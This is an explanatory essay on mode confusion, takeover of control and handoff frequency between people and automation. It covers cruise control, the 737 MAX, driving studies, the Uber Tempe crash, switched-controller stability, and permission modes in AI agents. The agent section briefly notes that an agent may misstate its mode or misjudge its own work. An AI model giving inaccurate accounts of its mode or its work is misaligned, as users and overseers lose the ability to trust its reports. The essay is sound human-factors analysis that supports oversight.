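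Even an operator who knows the rules perfectly sometimes can't predict what a system will do, because two of its states look the same. Degani once set his car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour in rain and slow traffic. When the rain stopped, he pressed the gas pedal, drove at about 60 for some ten miles, and forgot that the cruise control was engaged. On the exit ramp he released the pedal, expecting the car to keep slowing down. Just below 40, the cruise control took over and the car sped into an intersection, which was empty. Andre and Degani show that after the driver released the pedal, the car could either keep slowing down or return to the set speed, and that the controls didn't indicate which would happen.

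*Models of Human-Automation Systems* (Barshi, Degani and colleagues, 2024) identifies a similar problem in the original Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. On the previous 737, a pilot could stop the electric trim motor from pushing the nose down by pulling back on the control column. On the MAX, this still worked when the autopilot had commanded the movement, but not when the command came from a new system, MCAS. MCAS was active only when the autopilot was off and the pilot believed they were flying by hand. The cockpit did not show which system was responsible, so a pilot could not predict what pulling back would do.

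Bredereke and Lankenau turn the comparison into a general definition. Let P be the machine's safety-relevant behavior as the person perceives it, and M the behavior they expect. There is no mode confusion if:

traces(P) ⊆ traces(M) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(M)

A trace is a sequence of events that can happen. A failure is a trace paired with a set of events that the machine may block after it. In plain terms, the machine never does anything the person thinks impossible and never blocks anything they think certain.

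Under this definition, someone who knows the machine might do either of two things is not confused when it does one of them. Someone who expects that anything might happen can never be confused, but can't predict anything. Avoiding mode confusion is therefore a weaker goal than predictability. Bredereke and Lankenau still advise designers to make machines deterministic, because a person who has to keep several possibilities in mind can easily lose track.

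### Counting the modes

Partial autonomy adds modes because either the person or the machine may be performing each function. Suppose a driver can assign steering, speed and lane changes to the car separately. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to allocate the three functions, and the car can switch directly from each allocation to any of the other 7, giving 8 × 7 = 56 possible transitions. If the car always does everything, or the driver always does, there is one allocation and no transitions. With n functions, there are 2ⁿ allocations and 2ⁿ(2ⁿ − 1) transitions, so five functions give 32 allocations and 992 transitions.

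Of the 56 changes, 24 transfer one function, 24 transfer two at once, and 8 transfer all three. A driver who notices that the car has stopped steering may not notice that it has also stopped controlling the speed.

Designers can rule out many of these combinations, so the real number may be smaller. It can also be larger. Andre and Degani found five configurations for speed alone:

- the cruise control is off
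- it is on, with no speed set
- it has a speed stored but is waiting for the driver to press "resume"
- it is engaged, but the driver is overriding it with the gas pedal
- it is controlling the speed

The driver controls the speed in the first four configurations, but the car can take over without a further command only in the fourth. Three independent functions with five configurations each would have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations.

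The number of modes also depends on how "mode" is defined. In *The States and Modes debate*, an exchange among safety engineers, Chambers (2026) argues that a mode is structurally just a state and that the separate word causes confusion. Bredereke and Lankenau count two states as different modes only if the machine might later behave differently in a way that affects safety, which can reduce the number considerably.

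More modes do not necessarily cause more confusion. The cruise control has only one transition that happens without the driver doing something at that moment, and that transition surprised Degani. A design with 56 transitions, all of which the driver commands and can see, may be easier to follow than a design with one hidden transition.

### Automation that hides its modes

Highly automated systems have modes too, and much of the evidence from aviation suggests that more autonomy makes them harder to follow. Sarter and Woods point out that when a system can carry out long sequences by itself, a wrong setting may have no visible effect for a long time. Pilots in the survey gave their worst explanations for two events that both involved the flight management computer, the most automated part of the cockpit.

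Experienced pilots seem to have learned that less autonomous modes can be easier to predict. In the simulator experiment, where pilots had to join a course soon after takeoff, 93% of the experienced pilots chose a simple mode that they set directly on a panel, compared with 17% of those still in training. The rest chose the more automated option, which required more programming. Simple modes generally responded only to the pilot's commands and did not start sequences of their own.

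However, airline pilots have to supervise the automation and may have to take over, no matter how much of the flight it handles. Because the whole system is still only partly autonomous, these studies cannot show what would happen if nobody had to intervene. A passenger has no controls and so cannot make a mode error, but can still be surprised if a hidden mode makes the flight late or sends it somewhere else. Full autonomy would therefore eliminate mode errors but not necessarily unpredictable results.

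Some fixed restrictions reduce confusion by removing modes or limiting what they can do. Sarter and Woods's first proposed remedy is fewer and simpler modes. The Flight Safety Foundation mentions policies that prohibit pilots from using certain modes. Rushby's last repair disabled a button in one mode. After the two accidents, the MAX's revised control logic allowed MCAS to activate only once, so its commands could no longer accumulate until the pilot lacked the strength to counter them, as Barshi and colleagues explain.

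Designers can also keep a mode but make it matter less. Bredereke and Lankenau studied a robotic wheelchair that automatically steers around obstacles while the user holds a joystick. A user who doesn't notice the switch to obstacle avoidance may not steer back afterward, which would leave the wheelchair on the wrong course. To prevent this, the software returns the wheelchair to its original heading if the joystick has not moved, so the user no longer needs to know that the mode changed.

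Sarter and Woods also considered "management by consent", which is close to an approval gate. Every member of the team, human or machine, would have to agree to an input before it took effect. They thought this could help pilots predict the automation's later behavior, because it would leave a trace of earlier decisions. But it seemed counterproductive to them if automation was meant to reduce the pilot's workload. They did not test the idea, so it supports human checks only as informed opinion.

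A restriction can add or remove modes, depending on its design. Letting a person take over one function at a time adds modes, while taking away an option removes them. An approval gate may do either. If it applies to every payment, the user has one rule to remember, but if it applies only above a certain amount or stops applying after the first approval, the user has to know whether each payment needs approval.

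### Permission modes in AI agents

AI agents have modes in the same sense. Coding agents commonly offer a planning mode, in which the agent reads files and proposes changes, and an acting mode, in which it makes them. Suppose a user types "clean up the old test files" believing the agent is in planning mode, but it is in acting mode. The user has made a mode error, and the agent deletes files instead of proposing changes.

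Auto-approval settings resemble the cruise control. A user may tell an agent to stop asking about a certain kind of command, forget an hour later, and wrongly expect to be asked. If an agent can search, send messages and make payments, each with or without approval, the user faces the same 8 settings and 56 possible changes as the driver. Approving a plan may also change the mode indirectly, if the agent treats the approval as permission for every step.

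Rushby's method should work well for these settings, because ordinary software enforces them and they follow a finite set of rules. A developer could check whether any sequence of clicks leaves a user expecting an approval request that the agent will not send. The method is less useful for predicting what the agent does within a mode, because the mode determines which actions the agent can take without asking, but not which ones it will choose. An autopilot in vertical speed mode holds the selected vertical speed, but an agent's steps can vary from run to run in the same mode.

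Pilots in the highly automated cockpits that Sarter and Woods studied typically wondered what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next. Unlike those pilots, an agent's user can ask the system these questions, and a correct answer would provide much of the feedback that the cockpits lacked.

But the answer may be wrong, because a language model generates it as text that need not match the permissions the surrounding software enforces. Agents can also misjudge their own work, as Claude 3 Haiku did on the airline tasks. The light in Rushby's model helped the forgetful pilot because it displayed the exact variable that controlled the autopilot. A mode indicator on an agent's screen can be equally dependable if it reads directly from the permission settings. An agent's statement that it is "only planning" has no such guarantee, so a user who relies on it may be wrong about the mode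 even after checking.

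## What goes wrong when control changes hands

A person can know which mode a machine is in and still not be ready to take over. Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while the driver reads messages, as the manufacturer allows. A broken-down truck is blocking the lane, and the car's software cannot find a way past, so it sounds a chime. Researchers call this signal a takeover request, and the time left before the car reaches the truck is the driver's time budget.

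The driver first has to notice the chime and look up. Then they have to work out how far away the truck is, what is in the next lane and how fast everything is moving, all of which someone who had been steering all along would already know. Next they decide whether to brake or change lanes, put their hands and feet back on the controls, and act. Their steering still takes some time to settle as they get used to the car again.

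These stages can overlap, and a driver may grab the wheel before working out why the chime sounded. *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, from the British driverless-car project Venturer, describes a 2009 study in which drivers responded to the handover signal immediately but braked less effectively than they did in manual driving. The review attributes this to their poorer awareness of the situation.

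The most common measure, takeover time, runs from the request to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. If there is no request, it runs from the event that requires a response. It leaves out the settling stage and does not show whether the driver understood what they were responding to.

A person taking over from a software agent goes through similar stages but usually has more time, because a booking agent can often stop and leave the page open, while a car keeps moving. The traveler who took over the browser still had to work out what the agent had searched for and ruled out, which the login page didn't show.

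### Why the person is unready

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation". Designers automate a task partly because people are unreliable at it, then leave people to handle the cases the designers could not automate, which are often the hardest. The person also no longer gets any practice on the easy cases. As the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) summarizes the argument, more advanced automation makes the person's contribution more crucial but makes them less likely to have the manual skills it requires. Their workload is also likely to be high when they take over.

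Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the related out-of-the-loop problem. The loop is the cycle of observing, deciding, acting and seeing the result. Someone who only monitors a machine does not go through this cycle, so they know less about the situation when the machine fails. The National Academies list three causes: people are poor at staying vigilant and may trust the machine too much, the machine may give little feedback about what it is doing, and people are less engaged when the machine does more of the work.

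Restricting the machine helps somewhat. According to the National Academies' review, people had better awareness under intermediate levels of automation than under full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the problem. More reliable automation can also make people less prepared, because they rarely have to step in and so have less reason to pay attention. They often have other work to do, since freeing up their time is usually why someone automated the task.

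The same review cites studies in which short periods of manual control kept people engaged and preserved their skills. Handoffs can therefore also help, depending partly on how often they happen.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, each for a group of drivers under one set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

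To find out what causes such large differences, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which held other factors constant. A positive number in the table means drivers took longer.

| Change in conditions | Average difference in takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| A larger time budget | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s | Six or more |
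| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | Six or more |
| A second takeover instead of a first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

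A long takeover time is not necessarily a bad sign, as the first row shows. Drivers who have more time take longer to take over, and an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found that they also do it better. A slow driver may be unable to respond faster or may see no need to.

The predictability of a takeover depends on the spread of drivers' takeover times as well as the average. Across 397 sets of conditions, the average and the standard deviation correlated at 0.82, so conditions with slower takeovers also tended to have more varied times. In one experiment, drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24. In another, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3. Giving drivers more time may therefore improve the quality of a takeover while making its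 timing harder to predict.

One result supports keeping the driver involved. Takeovers took an average of 2.14 seconds in studies of partly automated cars, whose drivers have to watch the road, and 2.80 seconds in studies of cars that let drivers do something else. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for factors such as urgency and the use of handheld devices.

Almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used real cars. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that averages hide individuals who took much longer, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. A designer who plans around the average of 2.72 seconds therefore doesn't allow enough time for the drivers most likely to crash.

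Many experiments also hurry people by creating an emergency. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* describes a study of 26 drivers who handed over and resumed control when the car prompted them, without any urgent hazard. They either monitored the car or read a newspaper. Transitions took substantially longer than in earlier research, and reading made them significantly longer. Planned handoffs, such as those before leaving a motorway, are likely to be more common in ordinary driving than emergencies.

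### How long steering takes to settle

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) kept measuring drivers after they first touched the wheel, and also tested whether it helps to return control at regular intervals. Each participant drove on a simulated motorway several times. On one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes, and the driver steered for a minute before it came back on. On another, it switched off when an eye tracker showed that the driver had looked away from the road for at least ten seconds. The paper reports results for 37 people and compares the first return of control on each drive.

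On both drives, drivers took about 10 seconds to properly resume control. Their steering corrections then rose sharply and steadied only after about 35 to 40 seconds. A typical study of takeover time would have counted these drivers as in control long before that.

Drivers did better overall after the regular returns. During the first minute, they paid steadier attention to the road and made significantly more of the small steering corrections that Merat and colleagues associate with better control. After the irregular returns, drivers' gaze kept wandering for up to 40 seconds, and they slowed down more. Their lane position also appeared less steady, but that difference was not statistically significant.

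The drivers' minimum speeds also varied more after the irregular returns, with a standard deviation of 6.36 meters per second (about 14 miles per hour), compared with 1.75 meters per second (about 4 miles per hour) after the regular returns. It would therefore have been harder to predict how far a car would slow down after an irregular return. Merat and colleagues do not report a test of this difference, and a few drivers who slowed sharply could account for much of it.

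The experiment cannot show that irregular timing was the cause, because the irregular returns happened only when drivers were already looking away. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond about half a second faster when they can anticipate a request. This is some independent evidence that timing matters, though it comes from only a few studies.

The irregular rule also helped some drivers stay attentive, a benefit that the comparison of first returns leaves out. By the third time the automation switched off, around half the drivers had learned to keep it on by watching the road.

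### What drivers think the car will do

Real drivers often have to decide to take over without a request from the car, which means predicting what it is about to do. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American owners of partly automated cars, 12 of whom drove Teslas. The owners had their own theories of why the cars behaved unexpectedly. One thought the car stopped when there was too much around it to process. Another, who drove a different make, thought the system stopped working on empty roads because it had too little input. A third believed the car steered around an obstacle only if it resembled a traffic cone.

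These theories affected when people used the automation. One owner avoided it in crowded tourist areas, and so was already in control if trouble started. But the owners lacked the information to check their theories, and a wrong theory could make someone take over too late or in the wrong place. The interviews can't show how often this happens, and the participants were mostly men who had chosen to buy these cars.

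### The lumberjack dispute

If better automation leaves people less ready to take over, it should help while it works but do more harm when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of studies from several fields by Onnasch and colleagues. They concluded that "more automation yields better human-system performance when all is well" (quoted by the National Academies), but that it also makes people more dependent on the automation and can worsen performance when the automation fails.

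They measured the degree of automation, which is higher when the machine does more of the work and when it handles later stages, such as choosing and carrying out an action. As the degree increased, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people became less aware of the situation and coped worse with failures. On this view, designers have to choose between good routine performance and keeping people ready to handle failures. The pilot study *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* is consistent with the claim about routine performance, since pilots made larger tracking errors when flying manually than with either level of automation.

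The participants in the meta-analysis were mostly novices doing laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions on expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, and did not find the trade-off.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that aspects of the simulation, the measures and the results limit what one can conclude. The null result may mean that experts know their plant well enough to compensate for whatever the automation does, or that the experiment could not detect a real effect. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question more broadly whether the existing data can guide the design of complex work, and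 ask why designers still rely on a model that predicts so poorly.

The evidence for the effect is therefore stronger for novices than for experts. Most people who use AI agents have no training in supervising them, so they probably resemble the novices more than the plant operators. That is a reason to take the effect seriously for AI agents, although none of these studies involved them.

Even if the effect is real, it is not enough to decide how much autonomy a machine should have. In an invented example, a car's automation fails on 100 of every 1,000 trips, and its driver mishandles 10% of the failures, so 10 trips end badly. A more reliable version fails on only 10 trips, but the driver is now out of practice and mishandles half of the failures, so 5 trips end badly.

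The average trip has become safer, although each failure is more dangerous. Before setting out, a passenger can predict a good outcome with more confidence. But once the automation has failed, the passenger can expect a recovery with only 50% confidence, down from 90%. If the driver mishandled all ten failures, the improved car would be no safer than the old one.

The lumberjack effect can support an argument for less automation, to keep the driver in practice, or an argument for not relying on the driver at all. The second argument is that if people recover badly from rare failures, the machine should be able to reach a safe state without them, for instance by pulling over. The studies don't show which position is right, because they compare how well people recover at different degrees of automation and don't test a design that works without human recovery.

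Control can also pass from the person to the machine. The US Air Force has a system that takes control of a fighter aircraft when it detects that the pilot is about to hit the ground. According to the National Academies, it has saved several lives but may also make pilots more complacent. The person does the routine work and the machine is the fallback, so nobody has to catch up on the situation in the last few seconds.

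Designers may also be able to reduce the effect without changing how much the machine does. Slides hosted by NASA suggest making automation more transparent so that people stay aware of the situation. But according to the National Academies, transparency helps only once the person is paying attention to the system.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with experimental self-driving software and one operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its first findings in *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*.

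According to that report, Uber said it had not enabled emergency braking while the vehicle was under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The operator was supposed to intervene, but the system was not designed to alert them. News outlets repeated this account, including KQED in *Uber SUV Detected Pedestrian But Didn't Slow Before Fatal Crash*.

The final report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains that Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

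Uber's software could brake by itself, but in an emergency it held off braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 meters per second squared (about 0.71 g) or a very abrupt change in deceleration. Uber added the pause because it was worried about false alarms. The pause also gave the operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert them when the pause began.

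If the danger remained after one second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. If hard braking would not prevent it, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down toward the center console |
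| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changes the label several times and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency and begins the one-second pause | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Continues the pause | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow the car gradually | Looking at the road |
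| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. Records showed that the operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

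About 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and they took control three seconds later without trouble. In the emergency, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The fastest average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues collected was 0.69 seconds, so the operator effectively had to notice the hazard without help.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and respond. In the most urgent situations that Zhang and colleagues examined, takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds. An operator with their eyes on the road and hands near the wheel, as Uber required, should have been faster than that, but even they would have had little time to spare.

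Volvo's simulations come close to comparing the same car with and without the restriction. Volvo simulated 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked and assumed the driver did nothing. With its standard automatic braking on, the car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but a British testing organization also recreated the crash on a closed course. With that braking on, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

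Removing only the one-second pause would have made much less difference. By a rough calculation, if Uber's software had braked immediately but within its limits, the speed at impact would have fallen from 39 miles per hour to between 30 and 35.

Uber's limits made the car's behavior smoother and probably easier to predict in ordinary traffic. But they also made the whole system's behavior in an emergency depend on where one person was looking. The operator, who was the fallback, spent 34% of the driving time looking down toward the console instead of at the road. A bystander couldn't know this, and Uber rarely checked the in-car camera recordings that could have shown it.

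The worry about erratic braking had some basis. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's self-driving test cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say whether unexpected braking contributed to these collisions, but a car that brakes hard for nonexistent hazards endangers the traffic behind it.

The crash also does not show that the same software would have been safe with more autonomy. The software never classified the pedestrian as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and would not have done so sooner without an operator.

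When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it gave the car more authority to brake and strengthened human oversight. The software no longer paused in emergencies, and Volvo's braking system stayed on. A second operator rode in each car, and a camera triggered an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber lowered the top test speed from 45 miles per hour to 25, and reported that removing the pause did not increase false alarms at that speed.

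## How often control changes hands

A single handoff can go smoothly. Nineteen minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator took over within three seconds of an alert. But some restrictions require many handoffs. An agent that must ask before every purchase or file change may pass control to its user and back dozens of times in an afternoon. If each handoff carries some risk, frequent handoffs should make the system less predictable. However, they also keep the person in practice and aware of what has been happening.

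### Two stable controllers that fail together

Control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine close to a target, offers a proof that switching can do harm even when both parties are reliable. Let x and y be two measures of how far a machine is off target, and let x′ and y′ be their rates of change per second. Either of two automatic controllers can run the machine:

controller 1: x′ = −0.1x + y, y′ = −10x − 0.1y

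controller 2: x′ = −0.1x + 10y, y′ = −x − 0.1y

Under either controller alone, x and y swing back and forth about every two seconds. The swings shrink by roughly 10% a second until the machine settles. But if a supervisor uses controller 2 whenever x and y have the same sign and controller 1 otherwise, the deviation roughly triples every half second.

| Time | Controller used in the last half second | x | y |
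|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 s | 1 | 0 | −3.0 |
| 1.0 s | 2 | −9.1 | 0 |
| 1.5 s | 1 | 0 | 27.2 |
| 2.0 s | 2 | 82.0 | 0 |

TU Delft's *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems*, a set of lecture slides, gives the same example at ten times the speed.

Controller 1 turns a deviation of 1 in x into about 3 in y, then half a second later into about 0.9 in x. Controller 2 shrinks the deviation to about a third as it moves from x to y, then triples it on the way back. Running alone, each controller shrinks the deviation about as much as it enlarges it, but the supervisor's rule uses each one only while the deviation is growing and switches to the other before it can shrink. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, describe such failures in terms of energy, which frequent switching adds faster than the controllers can absorb it.

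If the supervisor reverses the rule, the machine settles much faster than under either controller alone, because the deviation falls to less than a third of its previous value every half second. The reversed rule produces the same number of switches as the original but uses the other controller at each stage of the swing.

A supervisor who knows nothing about the swing can still be safe by switching slowly. A switch at the worst moment can enlarge the deviation by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and the next controller needs time to work that off. If each controller stays in charge for at least τ seconds, the machine will settle as long as:

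√10 × e^(−0.1τ) < 1, which means τ > 11.5 seconds

Engineers call this minimum the dwell time. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues (2007) give a general formula for it in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* and warn that such estimates are usually too cautious. In this example the estimate is nearly exact. If the supervisor holds each controller for 11.42 seconds, the deviation can still grow by about 1% per switch.

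Below the dwell time, slower switching is not always safer. The next table shows what happens if the supervisor alternates the controllers on a fixed schedule, regardless of x and y.

| Time each controller is in charge | Long-run change in the deviation over one turn each |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | Shrinks by 2% |
| 0.5 s | Grows ninefold |
| 1.0 s | Shrinks by 18% |
| 1.5 s | Grows more than sevenfold |
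| 12 s | Shrinks by 91% |

Switching control every half second causes serious problems because the interval matches the natural rhythm of the machine's motion. The problems don't occur when control switches every tenth of a second, because the two controllers then act like a single controller that averages them.

Occasional quick switches are also harmless in the long run. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that a machine with stable controllers settles if switching is slow enough on average. Their condition is:

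number of switches in a period ≤ N₀ + (length of the period)/τ

The allowance N₀ permits bursts of switching. With N₀ = 3 and an average of 12 seconds, a supervisor could switch up to eight times in a minute, including several times in quick succession. The deviation might become large during a burst, but it would eventually die away.

Tests that use only regular schedules can also be misleading. Morris (2025), in *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability*, constructed a system with four settings that settles under every repeating schedule but is not guaranteed to settle when the switching follows no pattern. Testing it on regular schedules would never reveal the problem.

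The example shows that two parties who each do a job reliably won't necessarily do it reliably when they take turns. It gives no estimate of how often a person and an agent should trade control, because people and language-model agents don't follow fixed equations as linear controllers do. A person who sees a situation getting worse can stop switching, and a wrong booking doesn't fade at 10% a second if everyone leaves it alone.

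### Bumpless transfer

Engineers treat the jolt when control switches as a separate problem. Suppose an automatic controller has a valve 40% open, and an operator takes over and opens it to 60%. If the controller later resumes from its old setting, the valve snaps back to 40%. Engineers call a transfer without this jolt "bumpless".

On ISA Interchange, a blog for automation engineers, one practitioner described what the term usually means in his plants. When the operator takes over, the valve stays where it is. When the controller resumes, it starts from the valve's current position and adopts the current reading, such as the temperature, as its new target. The return is smooth, but the controller could end up holding a temperature that nobody chose. An observer who saw no jolt might wrongly expect the controller to still be using the old target.

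A smooth signal at the moment of transfer does not guarantee good control afterward. In *On Bumps and Reduction of Switching Transients in Multicontroller Systems*, Yamé and Kinnaert (2007) trace the problem to the incoming controller's memory. Many controllers act on a running record of past errors, but while one is disconnected, its record has no relation to what is happening in the plant. They show that the disturbance after a switch depends on the gap between the state of the controller and plant at that moment and the state they would have reached if the new controller had been in charge all along. If the gap is zero, control will be good even if the valve moves abruptly.

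Their remedy is to feed the plant's actual input to all the waiting controllers to keep each one's memory up to date. The booking agent in the flight example got no such update and resumed with no record of the traveler's seat change. Software could give the agent a log of the traveler's actions, or make it reread the page before acting. Keeping the person up to date is harder, because it takes attention that the automation was supposed to free.

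Bumpless transfer would not have helped the two-controller machine. Its controllers have no memory, because their commands depend only on the current x and y, and neither jumps when the supervisor switches. Yamé and Kinnaert assume that someone has already designed a stable switching policy. A well-designed handoff can therefore reduce the harm from each change of control, but it does not make every pattern of changes safe.

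### What a handoff has to be worth

A simpler calculation is more useful for most office tasks. Suppose an agent must get all twenty steps of a task right, and it gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, it completes 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of such tasks.

A manager now gives every second step to a person, who gets each one right 99.5% of the time. Each of these steps requires a handoff to the person and back, and the whole exchange preserves everything that matters 97% of the time. The success rate becomes:

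0.99¹⁰ × 0.995¹⁰ × 0.97¹⁰ = 63%

The person is twice as reliable as the agent, but the task fails about twice as often when they share it as when the agent works alone. Without handoff errors, the success rate would be 86%. To match the agent working alone, each handoff must fail less than about 0.5% of the time, the same as the person's advantage over the agent on each step.

The result depends heavily on how the manager groups the person's ten steps.

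| Handoffs for the person's ten steps | Success rate if each handoff works 97% of the time | Highest handoff failure rate that matches the agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 81% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 74% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 63% | 0.5% |

With one handoff, involving the person slightly improves the success rate. The person does the same work in every row. A rule that collects all the decisions for one review could therefore succeed where one that interrupts ten times fails, if the task's steps can be grouped.

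The change also affects predictability. Under the formula p(1 − p) from the coin example, the expected squared error of the best forecast rises from 0.15 to 0.23 when the success rate falls from 82% to 63%. (A rate of 18% would be as easy to forecast as 82%, since an agent can fail predictably.)

The calculation leaves out an important benefit of involving a person, who may catch the agent's earlier errors. If the person finds and repairs every one, the success rate with ten handoffs rises to 70%, still below 82%, but the highest tolerable failure rate per handoff triples to 1.5%. If handoffs fail 1% of the time, involving the person would raise the success rate to 86% if they repaired every earlier error, but lower it to 78% if they repaired none.

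The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. The 97% is invented, so the example can't show whether real handoffs pass the test. Experiments that interrupt AI agents partway through their work are a better source for that number.

### Pilots who take turns with automation

Researchers in the late 1980s and 1990s studied frequent handoffs because they hoped to build adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between a pilot and a machine as the pilot's workload changes. Such a system takes over a task when the pilot is overloaded and returns it when the workload drops. But regaining control takes effort, which can raise the workload again and trigger another takeover. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation in adaptive function allocation*, warned that control might oscillate in this way and tested how pilots cope with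 rapid changes of control.

Six pilots used a flight stick to keep a drifting crosshair on a target while also managing fuel and resetting warning lights and gauges. A computer did the tracking for 15, 30 or 60 seconds, then returned it to the pilot for the same length of time. The display showed whether the pilot or the computer was in control. Each pilot completed nine five-minute trials, one for each combination of the three durations and three levels of difficulty.

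Pilots tracked best with 15-second turns, significantly better than with 60-second turns, although the researchers had expected the short cycles to be distracting. Pilots also tended to report more mental effort and time pressure with the short turns, though these differences fell just short of statistical significance. Cycle length had no detectable effect on the other two tasks.

A further analysis suggests that the handoffs contributed little to the difference. In the first 15 seconds after each return of control, pilots tracked equally well regardless of cycle length. Their errors built up later in the longer turns. The 60-second condition may therefore have been worse because pilots had to track by hand for longer without a break. Pilots and the machine took turns tracking in every condition, so the experiment can't show whether taking turns was better than not switching.

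The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that very short cycles are disruptive. This fits the pilots' comments better than their scores. The five pilots who answered the final questionnaire found the changes moderately distracting, and three said they could not immediately track at their best after a period of automation. A later paper, *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance*, also calls cycling "a problematic long-term strategy" because of the problems handovers cause. The 1995 experiment had only six pilots and five-minute trials, so it can't rule out that the extra effort would eventually hurt performance.

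Slower cycles have produced more favorable results. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues, 1991), 24 non-pilots did similar tasks in four half-hour sessions. In each session, they worked manually for ten minutes, with automation for ten and manually again for ten. Automation improved performance on all the tasks, though the improvement was significant only early in the experiment. The researchers found no sign that people did worse after returning to manual control. They defined ten minutes as a "short" cycle, but it was 40 times as long as the shortest turns in the pilots' experiment.

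The clearest evidence that a handoff can help comes from *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). Participants in a flight simulation watched an automated engine display for failures while doing two other tasks, over three 30-minute sessions. During the first 40 minutes, all groups usually missed the failures. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only the members who had been monitoring poorly took over. A control group never did.

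After the automation resumed, both groups that had the opportunity for manual control detected significantly more failures than before. A person who misses fewer failures is a better safeguard, so the brief loss of automation probably made the whole system more predictable afterward. This supports keeping humans involved, but not frequent handoffs. Each participant took over at most once in 90 minutes, and did the task for ten minutes. Someone who only approves an agent's requests may get much less practice.

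Later researchers have generally read this literature as favorable. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists both the 1995 and 1996 experiments among studies that found benefits from adaptive automation, such as better performance or awareness. But one result is about how well people perform a task during rapid turns, and the other is about how alert they are after one long turn.

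### When either side can take control

The flight experiments mostly switched control on a schedule. In robots with variable autonomy, which a person can drive remotely or leave to drive themselves, both the operator and the software may be able to take control at any time. They can then end up repeatedly overriding each other.

*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) compared two methods of deciding when the software should switch control. Thirteen people used each method once while guiding a simulated robot through a disaster site to look for points of interest. They also had to solve puzzles that distracted them from driving.

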